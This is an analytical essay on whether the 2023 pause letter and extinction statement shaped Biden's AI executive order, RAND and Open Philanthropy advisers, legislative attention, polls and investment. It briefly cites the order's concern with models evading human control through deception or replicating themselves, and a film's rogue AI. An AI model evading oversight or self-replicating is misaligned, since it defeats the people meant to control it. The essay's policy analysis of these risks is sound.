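That spring Arati Prabhakar, Biden's science adviser, showed him ChatGPT in the Oval Office. Biden had recently joked with Bruce Springsteen about an old Supreme Court case between New Jersey and Delaware, so an aide had the chatbot turn the ruling into a Springsteen song. Biden and Prabhakar also had it explain the dispute to a first grader and write a legal brief, according to Quartz, and Biden saw an AI-generated picture of his dog behind the Oval Office desk. Prabhakar recalled Biden's first reaction as "Wow, I can't believe it could do that."

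Levy (2024), in *The Behind the Scenes Techno-Wizardry of Arati Prabhakar*, a profile for WIRED, dates the demonstration to March 2023, whereas Diamond dates it to early April. April is the safer date because Diamond was writing within three months of the meeting and Levy more than a year after it. Newspapers reported the pause letter on 29 March, so by April aides could have been reacting to it. But Diamond also reports that people in the West Wing had already known for weeks that AI should be a top priority. If so, the change in priorities began around the middle of March, when GPT-4 came out and before the letter reached the press.

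By 5 April, Biden was publicly telling technology companies to address risks to society, the economy and national security (Miller, 2023, *Biden warns tech execs that they must ‘address the risks to society’*). This was a week after the letter made the news, so the letter may have affected the timing of his remarks. But the three risks did not include humans losing control of AI, the gravest risk raised in the letter.

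The closest personal link between the pause letter and the order is Tristan Harris, a former design ethicist at Google who signed the letter. In the spring, Reed invited him to the White House with colleagues from the Center for Humane Technology, a non-profit he co-founded. They told Reed that social media companies had long used algorithms to manipulate people's attention, and that new tools like ChatGPT would soon be able to instantly exploit holes in computer code and copy a voice from three seconds of speech. According to one participant, Harris said that society had lost its first battle with AI, which was over social media.

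Reed told Politico that the meeting hardened his view of the danger, which he described as AI's effect on "our ability to tell what's real and what's not". In a talk that March, Harris had said that half of AI researchers saw at least a 10 percent chance of human extinction from a failure to control AI. But when he met Biden in San Francisco in June, he concentrated on "truth, trust and democracy", as he said in an NPR interview published as KALW's *Takeaways from the roundtable with President Biden on artificial intelligence* (2023). Asked whether he shared the researchers' fear of extinction, he replied only that the stakes were "incredibly high".

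Harris did not need the letter to get a meeting with Reed, who had helped set up the Center for Humane Technology in 2018. Politico reports only that they met in the spring, so the meeting may have come before the letter. Harris, a signatory, influenced Reed, who led the work on the order, by briefing him, but this does not show that Harris's signature, or anyone else's, made a difference.

On 4 May Vice President Harris and senior officials met the heads of OpenAI, Alphabet, Microsoft and Anthropic at the White House. Biden dropped in and told them that their work had "enormous potential and enormous danger" (Fortune, 2023). In September the Future of Life Institute, which had organised the pause letter, listed "emergency White House meetings" among the events that had followed it (*As Six-Month Pause Letter Expires, Experts Call for Regulation*, 2023), but gave no evidence that the letter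 had caused the meetings.

### What officials named as causes

The explanation Diamond heard most often was ChatGPT. A member of the government's AI advisory committee said there had been a "wake-up call" inside the federal government since its release. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist who had worked on the AI Bill of Rights, thought the chatbot had managed to "democratize the fear" by spreading a concern specialists already had to the public. Several people also credited Jeff Zients, who became Biden's chief of staff in February. His office had senior officials meeting about AI two or three times a week.

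Reed told the Associated Press in an interview that Biden had seen fake pictures of himself and heard cloned voices. *Biden signing new AI order* (Boak and O'Brien, 2023), which draws on that interview, reports that the possibility of such fakes led the president to give priority to labelling and watermarking AI-generated material. He also wanted to protect older people from callers who used AI to imitate a relative.

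Regret about social media came up in both June and October. Officials believed Washington had acted too late on Facebook and its rivals, and they did not want to repeat the mistake. Reed had held this view for years. He worked with Common Sense Media, a children's media charity, between his jobs in the Obama and Biden White Houses. He later returned to lead its AI work, as it announced in *White House AI Chief Bruce Reed to Head Common Sense AI*.

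At Camp David, Biden watched *Mission: Impossible – Dead Reckoning Part One*, in which a rogue AI sinks a submarine. Reed, who watched it with him, said that if the president "hadn't already been concerned" before the film, he "saw plenty more to worry about". Fortune (2023) reported that the rogue AI had helped inspire Biden to sign the order. That is a poor reading of Reed's remark, which implies that Biden was already worried. Officials had also told Diamond in June that executive orders were on the way, before the film reached cinemas in July.

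Reed and his colleagues mentioned neither text, but that alone proves little. They had reasons to present Biden as curious and quick, and a president's staff gain little by admitting that an open letter changed his mind. However, Diamond's sources, who spoke within weeks of the extinction statement, also attributed the change to ChatGPT.

These causes explain only part of the order. Fear of scams and fake voices is a good reason to label synthetic material, but it does little to explain why companies should have to report large training runs or test whether a model can copy itself. Someone in the government was thinking about more extreme dangers. At a cabinet meeting that summer, members tried ChatGPT, and one asked it to make a bioweapon, which it could not do. Reed acknowledged that the White House worried about home-made bioweapons, but added that "we're just as worried about what scammers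 can do".

### The voluntary commitments

At the May meeting officials told the four companies to come back within a month with ideas for rules. Reed's office then worked with the industry on a document the firms might accept, and on 21 July seven companies agreed to it. Among other things, they promised to let third parties test their models before release. Some critics called the commitments toothless. Administration officials answered that the commitments were what they could get in a month.

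The extinction statement appeared after officials asked the companies for proposals and before the companies made their commitments. It may have put pressure on Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, since it would have been hard for them to refuse outside testing after publicly comparing their products to nuclear weapons. This is plausible, but no participant has reported it, and both men had already attended the 4 May meeting where officials asked for proposals. By 20 June, when Biden was in San Francisco, officials expected the companies to announce commitments the following month and were preparing executive orders to go with them.

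Labour and civil rights organisations, including the American Civil Liberties Union, were also pressing the White House for rules on harm that AI was already doing. Alexandra Reeve Givens, head of the Center for Democracy and Technology, told Politico that summer that she and her allies were trying to keep the government focused on algorithmic bias. Former president Obama pressed industry leaders about national security and discrimination, an aide told Good Morning America. In August Prabhakar promised that new safeguards would come "fast", according to Fortune's *White House science adviser says new safeguards against A.I. risks* (2023).

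Givens said she was "thrilled" with the order. It has whole sections on workers and civil rights. Its opening paragraph lists fraud, bias, disinformation, lost jobs, weak competition and national security, but does not mention extinction. Critics had feared that talk of catastrophe would draw attention away from the harms of existing systems, but that did not happen in this order. Reed told Politico that his job was "to lose sleep over both" kinds of risk.

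### What companies had to report

Biden went through the final text with his aides on 26 October, in a meeting that lasted 70 minutes instead of 30, and signed the order on 30 October. In section 4.2, the strictest part, he used the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets a president direct private industry for national defence, to make AI developers give the government information.

The duty applied to what the order calls dual-use foundation models. These are large general-purpose models that could pose a serious risk to security, the economy or public health. The definition gives three examples of such a risk:

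- making it much easier for non-experts to design or obtain chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons
- enabling powerful cyberattacks
- "permitting the evasion of human control or oversight" through deception

A company that was training such a model, or planning to, had to tell the Commerce Department about the training and how it was protecting the work from intruders. It also had to report who held the model's weights, how it secured them, and the results of its red-team tests, in which testers deliberately try to make a model do harm. Until NIST wrote guidance on such testing, companies had to include any findings on biological weapons, software vulnerabilities, the use of tools to influence events, and a model's ability to replicate itself.

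Nobody can measure in advance how dangerous a model will be, so the order used training compute as a temporary test. Companies had to report any model trained with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, or more than 10²³ if it was trained mainly on biological sequence data. Anyone who owned a computing cluster able to perform 10²⁰ operations a second also had to report its location and total power. Running at that speed, a cluster would reach the general threshold in 10²⁶ ÷ 10²⁰ = 10⁶ seconds, or about twelve days, and the biological threshold in about 17 minutes. In practice both would take longer, since no cluster runs at its theoretical maximum.

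These limits only determined when a company had to report. A company that crossed them could continue training and release the model, and the order gave officials no power to stop it. Fortune (2025) reported that President Trump repealed the order within hours of returning to office in January 2025.

### The American safety institute

NIST was given much of the technical work in section 4 and had 270 days to write guidelines for testing models. Section 4 does not mention a safety institute, but the administration announced one in the week of the Bletchley summit and placed it inside NIST. If British plans influenced that decision, the extinction statement may have had a small indirect effect on US policy through the British government, but no official has described the decision that way.

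The institute started with little money compared with Britain's taskforce, which had received £100 million. Chuck Schumer, then Senate majority leader, announced up to $10 million to establish it, according to Fortune (2026). The agency that housed it was short of staff in important technical fields, and many of its buildings were below acceptable standards. The Americans relied more on outsiders, through a consortium of about 200 "stakeholders" that Nover described in *Biden preaches AI safety*. The institute has survived the order's repeal and is now called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation.

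### The letter and the order side by side

The pause letter's list of policies can be set against the order clause by clause.

| The pause letter, March 2023 | The executive order, October 2023 | Match |
|---|---|---|
| A pause of at least six months, by moratorium if necessary | Nothing | None |
| Tracking of highly capable AI systems | Reports on models above 10²⁶ operations | Close |
| Tracking of large pools of computing power | Reports on the location and power of large clusters | Close |
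| Auditing and certification | NIST guidelines for tests; companies report their own results | Partial |
| Watermarks to tell real from synthetic | A report and then guidance on labelling; no duty on companies | Partial |
| Ways to track leaked models | Reports on how companies protect weights | Loose |
| Public money for technical safety research | Shared computing for researchers; four more AI research institutes | Loose |
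| Institutions to cope with economic and political disruption | Studies of AI's effect on jobs and of help for displaced workers | Loose |
| New regulatory authorities | New tasks for existing departments | None |
| Liability for harm | No general rule | None |

The two close matches both concern computing power. The other proposals resemble the order less closely in their details, which the organisers set out in April in the Future of Life Institute's *Policymaking in the Pause* (2023). They wanted accredited outside auditors to certify powerful systems before release, but the order left testing to the companies, with official guidance. They wanted any new national AI laboratory to devote a quarter of its resources to technical safety research, but the order's main research clauses reserve no share for it. Their watermarking proposal was partly about marking the model itself so that its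 owner could identify a stolen copy, whereas the order defines watermarking only as marking a model's outputs.

Even a close match could have come about without influence, because both texts could have drawn on the same earlier work. The institute described its recommendations as largely "a broader consensus among AI policy experts", and its footnotes cite the sources of that consensus. In December 2021 the economist Anton Korinek had proposed an agency that would set a threshold, perhaps of computing power, above which companies would face oversight and reporting duties. In August 2022 the Centre for Long-Term Resilience and several Anthropic employees sent the British government a detailed plan for monitoring compute. The pause letter itself quoted OpenAI on the possible need to limit the growth of compute.

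Other clauses also had origins that predate the letter. Section 4.2 directs the Commerce Department to propose rules requiring American cloud companies to identify their foreign customers and report when one of them trains a large model. The institute had asked for identity checks on buyers of computing power, but Biden was extending an order that President Trump had signed in January 2021. The clause on shared computing for researchers came from a task force set up by Congress, which had reported two months before the letter.

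Two documents can propose the same policy independently, so the better evidence that the order drew on the pause letter would be a feature peculiar to the letter. The order has none. It includes no pause and does not use GPT-4 as a yardstick. It also sets a threshold for models trained on biological data that is a thousand times lower than its general one, which the letter does not do. The lower threshold reflects concern about engineered diseases, which the letter's list of policies does not mention.

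Comparing the texts can only detect copying. The letter might have helped by prompting officials to revive older proposals, and the comparison would not show that.

### Help from RAND

There is better evidence of who supplied the ideas in section 4. RAND, a research organisation that has advised the US government since the 1940s, helped to draft that section of the order. Jason Matheny, RAND's chief executive, told an internal meeting in October 2023 that its analyses had "informed new export controls and a key executive action" due the following week. The Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence* quotes his remark.

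The extent of RAND's help is in dispute. Politico reported in December 2023 that a senior RAND scientist and his colleagues had given the White House "substantial" written drafts and had been particularly involved in section 4. A RAND spokesperson described the contribution as initial recommendations for some provisions. Both accounts appear in a letter from Senator Ted Cruz to Matheny, released by the Senate Commerce Committee (2024), in which Cruz demanded a full explanation. Cruz was not neutral, since he thought the order was a plan to control what Americans could say and called NIST's safety standards "woke".

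As further evidence of RAND's influence, Cruz noted that the order contained all six recommendations that Jeff Alstott, a RAND official, had made to a Senate subcommittee on 19 September. This argument has the same weakness as the comparison with the pause letter. In addition, RAND may already have been working on the order by September, so Alstott could have been recommending to senators what he knew was in the drafts. The case for RAND's influence is based on the drafts and on Matheny's own words, and there is no similar evidence for the letter's influence.

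Alstott and Matheny of RAND both wanted developers of advanced AI to be licensed, but the order does not require this. In April Alstott had circulated a licensing plan, which he said he had shared with about 40 congressional staff of both parties. He stressed that it was "not a RAND report" and asked recipients to keep it off the public internet. Matheny also recommended licensing to Congress.

### The donor behind the advisers

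A Politico investigation that autumn, *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington*, made Alstott's plan public. The investigation concerned Open Philanthropy, a foundation financed mainly by the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. The foundation is close to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good and has long taken the risk of an AI catastrophe seriously. It gave RAND $5.5 million in April 2023 for work on the risks of advanced AI and $10 million in May for biosecurity, to spend at Matheny's discretion. In October it gave another $10.5 million, recorded in Good Ventures' *RAND Corporation*.

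Open Philanthropy also set aside nearly $3 million in 2022 for the first fellows of what became the Horizon Institute for Public Service, which pays the salaries of technology specialists in government. By autumn 2023 current and former fellows were working in the departments of Defense, Homeland Security and State, in the offices of Schumer's three main allies on AI legislation, and at RAND. Deborah Raji, an AI researcher at Berkeley, expected the fellows to draw attention away from bias and misinformation, and to favour licensing rules that would entrench the largest companies. Tim Stretton, of the Project On Government Oversight, called the arrangement a conflict of interest, because Moskovitz had invested in Anthropic and his foundation had given money to OpenAI.

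Those named rejected this. Remco Zwetsloot, Horizon's director, said the programme did not pursue particular policies or select fellows for their beliefs about long-term risk. In an August 2022 document, the foundation had said it would consider candidates who shared its interest in global catastrophic risks, but that applicants need not hold any particular worldview. Mike Levine, speaking for Open Philanthropy, denied that money was a motive and said strict rules would cost Anthropic and OpenAI more than smaller firms. RAND's spokesperson said its rules prevented any funder from influencing its findings. Moskovitz promised to put any profit from Anthropic into philanthropy.

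The Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* (April 2026) draws on government records about Matheny's time in the White House, from March 2021 to June 2022. Before that, he had founded the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University, which received $97 million from Open Philanthropy between 2019 and 2021. The records show that Matheny recruited Ben Buchanan from CSET to work on AI policy. Georgetown kept paying Buchanan's salary, under a law that lets the government borrow staff from universities and non-profits.

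According to the same records, the federal government reimbursed Georgetown every month, so it would be wrong to conclude that a donor was paying a White House official. Buchanan told the newspaper that he had followed all the ethics rules and "answered only to President Biden and the senior White House staff", and that Trump had used the same law to hire AI experts. The Examiner cautioned that donors often choose people who already agree with them. The records end more than a year before the order, so they are evidence of who was advising the government, not of who wrote section 4. Neither newspaper's reporting on Horizon connects a fellow with the drafting.

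### Whether the statements strengthened this network

Open Philanthropy had built most of this by the end of 2022. Late that year it also gave $5.2 million to the Center for AI Safety, which later published the extinction statement. The statement and the advisers in Washington therefore shared a funder and should not be counted as independent signs of alarm. Matheny would have been running RAND and Alstott would have had his proposals even without the statement.

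Funding for the network grew in 2023. Good Ventures, the couple's other foundation, gave Horizon $11.8 million that year, about four times the original grant. The grants to RAND began in April, just after the pause letter. Semafor's *The new think tanks influencing AI policy in Washington* describes two new groups, Americans for Responsible Innovation, which co-founder Eric Gastfriend was paying for himself, and the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, whose parent body had received Open Philanthropy money the year before.

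The public warnings could explain all this, but ChatGPT could explain it equally well, since a foundation worried about AI had good reason to spend more once the technology was advancing quickly. When Open Philanthropy explained a later gift to RAND, it cited Matheny's record in government and research and the need to give policymakers good information, and did not mention a change in public opinion.

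The statements may have made officials more willing to listen to warnings about AI. A draft clause about models escaping human control might have seemed eccentric in 2021, but less so after the heads of three leading labs signed a statement about extinction. This is the most plausible way the statements could have affected the order, but nobody involved has confirmed or denied it.

But the same advisers had already shown that they could make policy without public alarm. In October 2022, before OpenAI released ChatGPT and five months before the pause letter, the administration restricted exports of advanced chips to China. Semafor described Buchanan as one of the policy's main architects. Once the president had decided, because of ChatGPT, that he needed an order, these advisers could probably have put a reporting rule into the 2023 order without either statement.

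## Measures of attention and opinion

Officials in London and Washington could say what had worried them in 2023, but probably not how much less they would have worried without the two statements. Counts of speeches, articles and searches provide another way to test the statements' effect. If the statements drew governments' attention, the counts should jump soon after 29 March 2023, when newspapers reported the pause letter, or after 30 May, when the extinction statement came out. If AI products were the main cause, the counts should jump when OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022 or GPT-4 in mid-March 2023.

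### Speeches, hearings and bills

Legislators talked about AI far more in 2023 than in any earlier year. The *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2024*, a statistical yearbook from Stanford University's Institute for Human-Centered AI (HAI), counts mentions of "artificial intelligence" in the proceedings of 80 countries' legislatures. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* adds a count of witnesses at US congressional hearings on AI.

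| Measure | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Mentions of AI in the legislatures of 80 countries | 1,247 | 2,175 |
| Witnesses at AI hearings in the US Congress | 18 | 131 |
| AI bills proposed in the US Congress | 88 | 181 |
| AI bills proposed in US state legislatures | 61 | 150 |
| US federal regulations that mention AI | 16 | 25 |
| Laws mentioning AI passed in 128 countries | 39 | 28 |

The last row shows a fall, unlike the others. Only two of the 28 laws passed in 2023 were mainly about AI, and Congress passed one of its 181 bills. The fall is a reason not to read the other rows as a measure of action, but it does not show that the talk was empty, because laws take longer than speeches.

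Because these are all yearly totals, a jump in January, mid-March or June would produce the same figure for 2023. The totals therefore cannot separate the effect of the statements from that of the products. Stanford HAI credits the rise in mentions to systems such as ChatGPT, and the 2026 edition calls the growth in witnesses consistent with the arrival of generative AI tools in late 2022. Both explanations are plausible, but they rest on the same yearly totals.

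Comparing countries gives limited evidence of the extinction statement's effect. British legislators mentioned AI 405 times in 2023, more than those of any other country, followed by the Americans with 240 and the Australians with 227. Over the previous seven years Britain had averaged about 155 mentions a year and the United States about 90, so both reached a little over two and a half times their earlier average. Britain's prime minister had publicly taken up the statement, while President Biden's aides did not cite it. If the statement had greatly increased general talk about AI in Britain, one might expect mentions there to have risen proportionally more than in the United States.

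The 2023 statements might have changed what speakers said about AI, which counts of parliamentary mentions do not measure. *The AI Index 2021 Annual Report* (2021) describes a search of Hansard, the official record of the British Parliament, that counted remarks containing the full phrase "artificial intelligence" or "machine learning" but left out the abbreviation "AI". Such a count would include a passing reference to artificial intelligence in a debate on farming, but would miss a peer's long warning that AI might end humanity if the peer used only the abbreviation.

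Figures from different editions of the series also cannot safely be combined. In Stanford HAI's *Policy and Governance*, a later count covering 75 countries, the total rises 21.3 per cent, from 1,557 in 2023 to 1,889 in 2024. Comparing that 2024 figure with the older figure of 2,175 for 2023 would wrongly suggest that legislators had begun to lose interest. There were still 102 witnesses in Congress in 2025.

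### News coverage and searches

According to *How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI* (2024), the share of news articles about AI with at least one reference to danger rose from 37.7 per cent before ChatGPT's launch to 44.8 per cent after it. The paper uses frame semantics, which groups words by the kind of situation they bring to mind, so "risk", "harm" and "safe" all count as references to danger. References to "AI risks" that did not specify any risk also became more common.

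The increase was moderate, from an already high level. The list of frames included deception, weapons and crime, so an article about telephone fraud could count as much as one about extinction. The comparison was only between coverage before and after the launch of ChatGPT, so it cannot show whether coverage changed again when the statements appeared.

Xian and colleagues, as described by Bruinsma and colleagues, found that English-language news coverage of generative AI peaked around both major technical advances and policy debates. Articles on regulation and security clustered at those peaks. British newspapers focused more on regulation and security than American ones, which gave more space to business and new technology. This fits the two governments' different emphases in 2023, though newspapers respond to politicians as well as influence them.

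The dates are clearer in Sweden. Bruinsma and colleagues found that the number of opinion pieces about AI began to climb in January 2023, after ChatGPT's release and more than two months before the pause letter made the news. The extinction argument also reached a mainstream newspaper more than a month before the letter. On 18 February, Göteborgs-Posten carried an article that accused the leading AI companies of playing Russian roulette, presented ChatGPT as only a small step from artificial general intelligence, and treated this as a major existential risk.

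Of the 74 Swedish pieces, 31 were mainly about short-term risks, 11 about long-term risks and 32 about neither. Politicians wrote none of the 11 on long-term risks. By this small measure, neither statement had led Swedish politicians to argue in print about extinction by late October 2023.

Google searches about existential risk from AI rose quickly in spring 2023 and later fell back. The rise came amid the release of GPT-4, the pause letter, a Time article by the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky calling for AI development to be shut down, Geoffrey Hinton's departure from Google, and the extinction statement. All five happened within eleven weeks, so it is very hard to tell how much of the rise was due to any one of them.

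### Why two months is too short

The usual tool for this kind of problem is an interrupted time series. The researcher fits a trend to the period before an event, extends it forward as an estimate of what would have happened anyway, and measures how far the later figures depart from it. In its simplest form the model is

yₜ = a + bt + cDₜ + d(t − T)Dₜ + eₜ

Here yₜ is the amount of attention in week t, and T is the week of the event. Dₜ is 0 before the event and 1 from then on. a + bt is the trend before the event, c is the jump at the event, d is the change in slope afterwards, and eₜ is random variation. A large c at the end of May would suggest that the extinction statement affected attention, but only if the earlier trend would have continued without it and nothing else important happened at about the same time.

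Both conditions are doubtful in 2023. The fifteen days between GPT-4's release and the news of the pause letter provide only two weekly observations for estimating GPT-4's own effect on attention. The roughly nine weeks between the news of the letter and the extinction statement also include Hinton's departure, the White House meeting and Altman's Senate testimony. Monthly data are worse because they provide only about two points between the statements. A line fits any two points exactly, which leaves no way to estimate the random variation.

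A newspaper that covered AI last week is more likely to cover it this week, so nine consecutive weeks provide less information than nine independent ones. A minister can tweet the same morning, but a committee needs weeks to arrange a hearing, so the effect of a letter in March may appear in June and look like an effect of the later statement. The British Parliament usually breaks for Easter and again in late May, which would leave gaps in a weekly count of Hansard close to when the two effects should appear.

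A better design would compare remarks about AI in general with remarks about AI causing extinction over time. New products should increase both, whereas the warnings should increase remarks about extinction more. The comparison would remove much of the effect of general excitement about chatbots. It still could not separate the effect of the extinction statement from that of Hinton's interviews, in which he gave the same warning in the same month.

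### Polls on the statements

Several pollsters have quoted the extinction statement word for word and asked people whether they agree that reducing the risk should be a global priority. Kestin and Soares (2026) collected the earlier results and added their own in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*.

| Date | People asked | Number | Share agreeing |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2023 | US voters (YouGov) | 1,001 | 70% |
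| 2024 | Harvard undergraduates | 273 | About 40% |
| March 2026, before a talk | Audience at Harvard | 89 | 93% |
| March 2026, after the talk | The same people | 89 | 96% |

These figures come from very different groups, so the sharp fall and recovery in concern that they appear to show in date order may not reflect a change in opinion. The voters were a national sample with no particular connection to the subject. The people in the last two rows had chosen to attend an evening event about the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Kestin and Soares warn that differences in population, timing and context limit any direct comparison.

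They suggest that the gap between their audience and the national poll is consistent with people giving the risk a higher priority as AI has advanced. The undergraduate survey is evidence against using the figures that way, because it came after the national poll, when AI was more capable, yet agreement was about 30 points lower. Chance alone would rarely produce such a gap with samples of this size, so who was asked evidently matters a great deal.

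None of these polls can show whether the statement changed anyone's mind. The sentence was new in May 2023, so there is no earlier result with the same wording to compare with the 70 per cent. It was also easy to agree, because respondents did not have to give anything up for this priority.

Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, cite a 2023 YouGov poll in which 43 per cent of respondents were at least somewhat concerned that AI would cause human extinction, and other polling in which about 60 per cent supported the six-month pause. If both figures are right, many people supported the pause for reasons other than concern about extinction, as did many of the letter's early signatories.

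Roussel and colleagues, two of whom work at the Future of Life Institute, go further and present such polls as part of the evidence that the world increasingly sees uncontrolled AI as costly. Their later figure is from 2025, when 64 per cent of Americans opposed developing superintelligence until it was demonstrably safe and controllable. That question was about a hypothetical machine far beyond human ability, whereas the 2023 question was about the next models after GPT-4, so the four-point difference between the results does not show a trend.

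At the Harvard event, at least, the same people answered before and after. Nate Soares, who co-wrote the book, spoke for about 13 minutes. Greg Kestin then questioned him for about 35 minutes and raised counterarguments, and the audience asked questions. Their median estimate of the chance that AI would cause extinction or permanent disempowerment rose from about 50 to about 70 per cent. Of the 15 people who had heard only a little about the subject, nine raised their estimate and none lowered it. Of the ten self-described experts, two lowered their estimate and none raised it.

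Soares was both the speaker and one of the two researchers measuring the speech's effect. About half of the roughly 180 people present completed both surveys, there was no comparison group, and nobody checked whether the change lasted. An hour of argument can apparently change the opinions of newcomers who are willing to attend, but this is weak evidence of how people reacted to a headline about a 22-word sentence.

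It is also unclear how much such opinions influence governments. In research reviewed by Bruinsma and colleagues, American state legislators responded strongly to public opinion, while Swedish voters in the 1980s and 1990s took their views on computers and robots from the parties. A 70 per cent result might therefore influence some legislatures more than others.

### An experiment with headlines

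There is much better evidence on whether talk of extinction makes individual readers care less about AI's present harms. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, ran three online experiments with 10,800 different participants in total. They recruited 3,000 Americans in February 2024, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 more Americans in June.

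Hoes and Gilardi randomly assigned each participant to one of four groups. One group read five headlines, with their opening lines, about AI as an existential threat. Another read five about immediate harms, a third read five about benefits, and the control group read none. The researchers took real headlines and had ChatGPT rewrite them all in the style of the New York Times, so that the headlines would differ in topic but not in writing style.

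Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely those outcomes were within ten years, and how large their impact would be. If extinction talk distracts people from immediate harms, those who read the existential headlines should have rated these harms lower than the control group did. The table gives the estimated effects of reading those headlines. The figures in brackets are p-values, adjusted because testing many hypotheses at once makes chance findings more likely. Researchers usually treat values below 0.05 as evidence of a real effect.

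| Rating | Scale | First test | Repeat in June |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | 1–5 | +0.28 (below 0.01) | +0.25 (0.01) |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm | 1–5 | +0.18 (below 0.01) | +0.12 (0.22) |
| Likelihood of immediate harm | 1–10 | +0.36 (0.37) | +0.07 (0.71) |
| Impact of immediate harm | 1–10 | −0.42 (0.051) | +0.11 (0.67) |

The headlines raised readers' ratings of AI's capacity for catastrophe by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. They did not consistently reduce concern about immediate harms, and in the first experiment they increased it. Readers in every group still rated immediate harms as more likely than existential ones. Hoes said in a University of Zurich announcement that discussing long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of alertness to present problems.

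One result does point towards distraction. In the May experiment, people who had read about extinction rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, with an adjusted p-value just above the usual significance threshold. The effect did not reappear in June. The June p-value implies a range of roughly −0.2 to +0.4 points, so a fall as large as the one in May looks unlikely, though a small one remains possible. But half of the May participants were British and all of the June participants were American, so the result has not been retested in Britain, whose government took up extinction risk most openly.

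The experiments also took place about a year after the two statements, when many participants had probably already read about AI and extinction. Five more headlines may have affected them less than the first ones did in spring 2023.

### Whether extinction crowded out present harms

In June 2023 Timnit Gebru, founder of the Distributed AI Research Institute, described talk of existential threat as a diversion by people who were themselves investing heavily in AI companies. Frederike Kaltheuner of Human Rights Watch wanted attention on known problems such as misinformation, biased data and the loss of privacy. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) includes both comments and reconstructs the argument behind them.

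*Views on AI aren't binary* (Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas, 2024) traces the quarrel between researchers concerned with bias and inequality and people worried about extinction to several years before the pause letter, which made it much more visible. According to the paper, the researchers believed that the other side had won over regulators, academics and funders, and had drawn money and talent away from existing problems. People worried about extinction disputed that there was such an imbalance. The paper points out that the two sides support many of the same policies, so a gain for one is less obviously a loss for the other.

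A House of Lords committee concluded that apocalyptic fears about AI were exaggerated and must not distract policymakers from more immediate issues, according to *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition*. But the committee also thought that catastrophic risks could not be ruled out.

Swoboda and colleagues find little support for the charge that warnings about extinction distract from AI's present harms. They argue that attention is not always fixed and that politicians kept acting on present harms. Biden's executive order dealt with bias and fraud, and in 2024 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed bills on deepfakes and vetoed one aimed at catastrophic risks from the largest models. Risto Uuk, a co-author, works at the Future of Life Institute, so the group is not neutral, but its examples are public and easy to check. However, Newsom's 2024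 veto is weak evidence about 2023, and the group accepts that there may be some trade-offs between the two kinds of risk.

The experiment by Hoes and Gilardi cannot settle whether the extinction-risk statements diverted governments from other AI harms. A participant can rate concern about extinction an eight and bias a nine, because one rating does not limit the other. Officials, however, have limited time, and hours spent preparing a summit on loss of control are not spent drafting rules on facial recognition. Readers might stay just as worried about bias while the government moved its staff elsewhere. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) makes the same distinction, accepting the result as evidence against distraction in individuals while leaving open the effect on institutional agendas, funding and regulators.

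For legislatures, the number of mentions of present harms matters as well as their share. If, for illustration, present harms accounted for 80 per cent of the 1,247 mentions of AI in 2022 and 60 per cent of the 2,175 in 2023, their share would have fallen by a quarter, but their number would have risen from about 1,000 to about 1,300. The laws passed in 2023 are at least compatible with a pattern like this. Stanford HAI found that they covered a wider range of subjects than before, including two laws each on civil rights, labour and education, though these numbers are very small.

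The critics also feared that company executives would dominate the discussion. According to Stanford HAI, industry supplied 28 per cent of the witnesses at congressional AI hearings in 2021–22 and 27 per cent in 2023–24, while the academic share rose from 19 to 25 per cent. Industry's share reached 37 per cent in 2025, but under a Congress and a president elected well after the statements. These figures exclude private meetings, where executives' access was probably more valuable.

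The critics' organisations continued to receive funding in the months after the statements. In August 2023 the Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased AI, $1.33 million over three years, compared with $570,000 over five years in 2021. That month it also gave Gebru's institute $1.1 million over two years. On 1 November, ten American philanthropies announced that they would put more than $200 million into work on AI's present harms. Foundations plan grants many months ahead, so these figures would not show a slower shift in their priorities.

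The best evidence for crowding out comes from the Bletchley Park summit. Three of its four round tables on risk dealt with subjects close to catastrophe, while the fourth had to cover democracy, human rights, fairness and equality together. British officials said beforehand that they did not mean to minimise these other harms, which they thought existing international processes and national governments could handle better. This division of work is reasonable, but it depends on those other bodies having the time and staff to do their part. Finding out whether they did would require examining their budgets and ministers' diaries, since surveys of newspaper readers don't measure this.

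## Where the money went, 2022 to 2026

Legislators talked about AI far more in 2023 than in 2022, but private investors put slightly less money into it. Over the same year, spending on Nvidia's AI chips more than quadrupled. The investment figures could seem to show that the two statements scared investors off, and the chip figures could seem to show the opposite, largely because they count different things.

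### Private investment

Stanford HAI defines private investment as venture capital, private equity and similar funding for AI companies that have raised more than $1.5 million since 2013. Its broader measure, corporate investment, also includes acquisitions, minority stakes and public share offerings. Neither measure covers what Google or Microsoft spend on their own data centres.

| Year | Private investment | Change | Corporate investment | Change |
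|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | $145.4bn | +97% | $360.7bn | +63% |
| 2022 | $113.0bn | −22% | $253.3bn | −30% |
| 2023 | $104.3bn | −8% | $201.0bn | −21% |
| 2024 | $151.5bn | +45% | $253.0bn | +26% |
| 2025 | $344.7bn | +128% | $581.7bn | +130% |

Investment began falling in 2022, before either statement appeared, and fell more slowly in 2023, when both came out. If the statements had deterred investors, the decline should have steepened that year.

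Like the yearly counts of speeches and bills, these investment totals might not show a dip in April and May 2023. The pause letter would have stopped work only at the few companies that train the largest models, but the totals also include investment in drones, legal software and medical devices.

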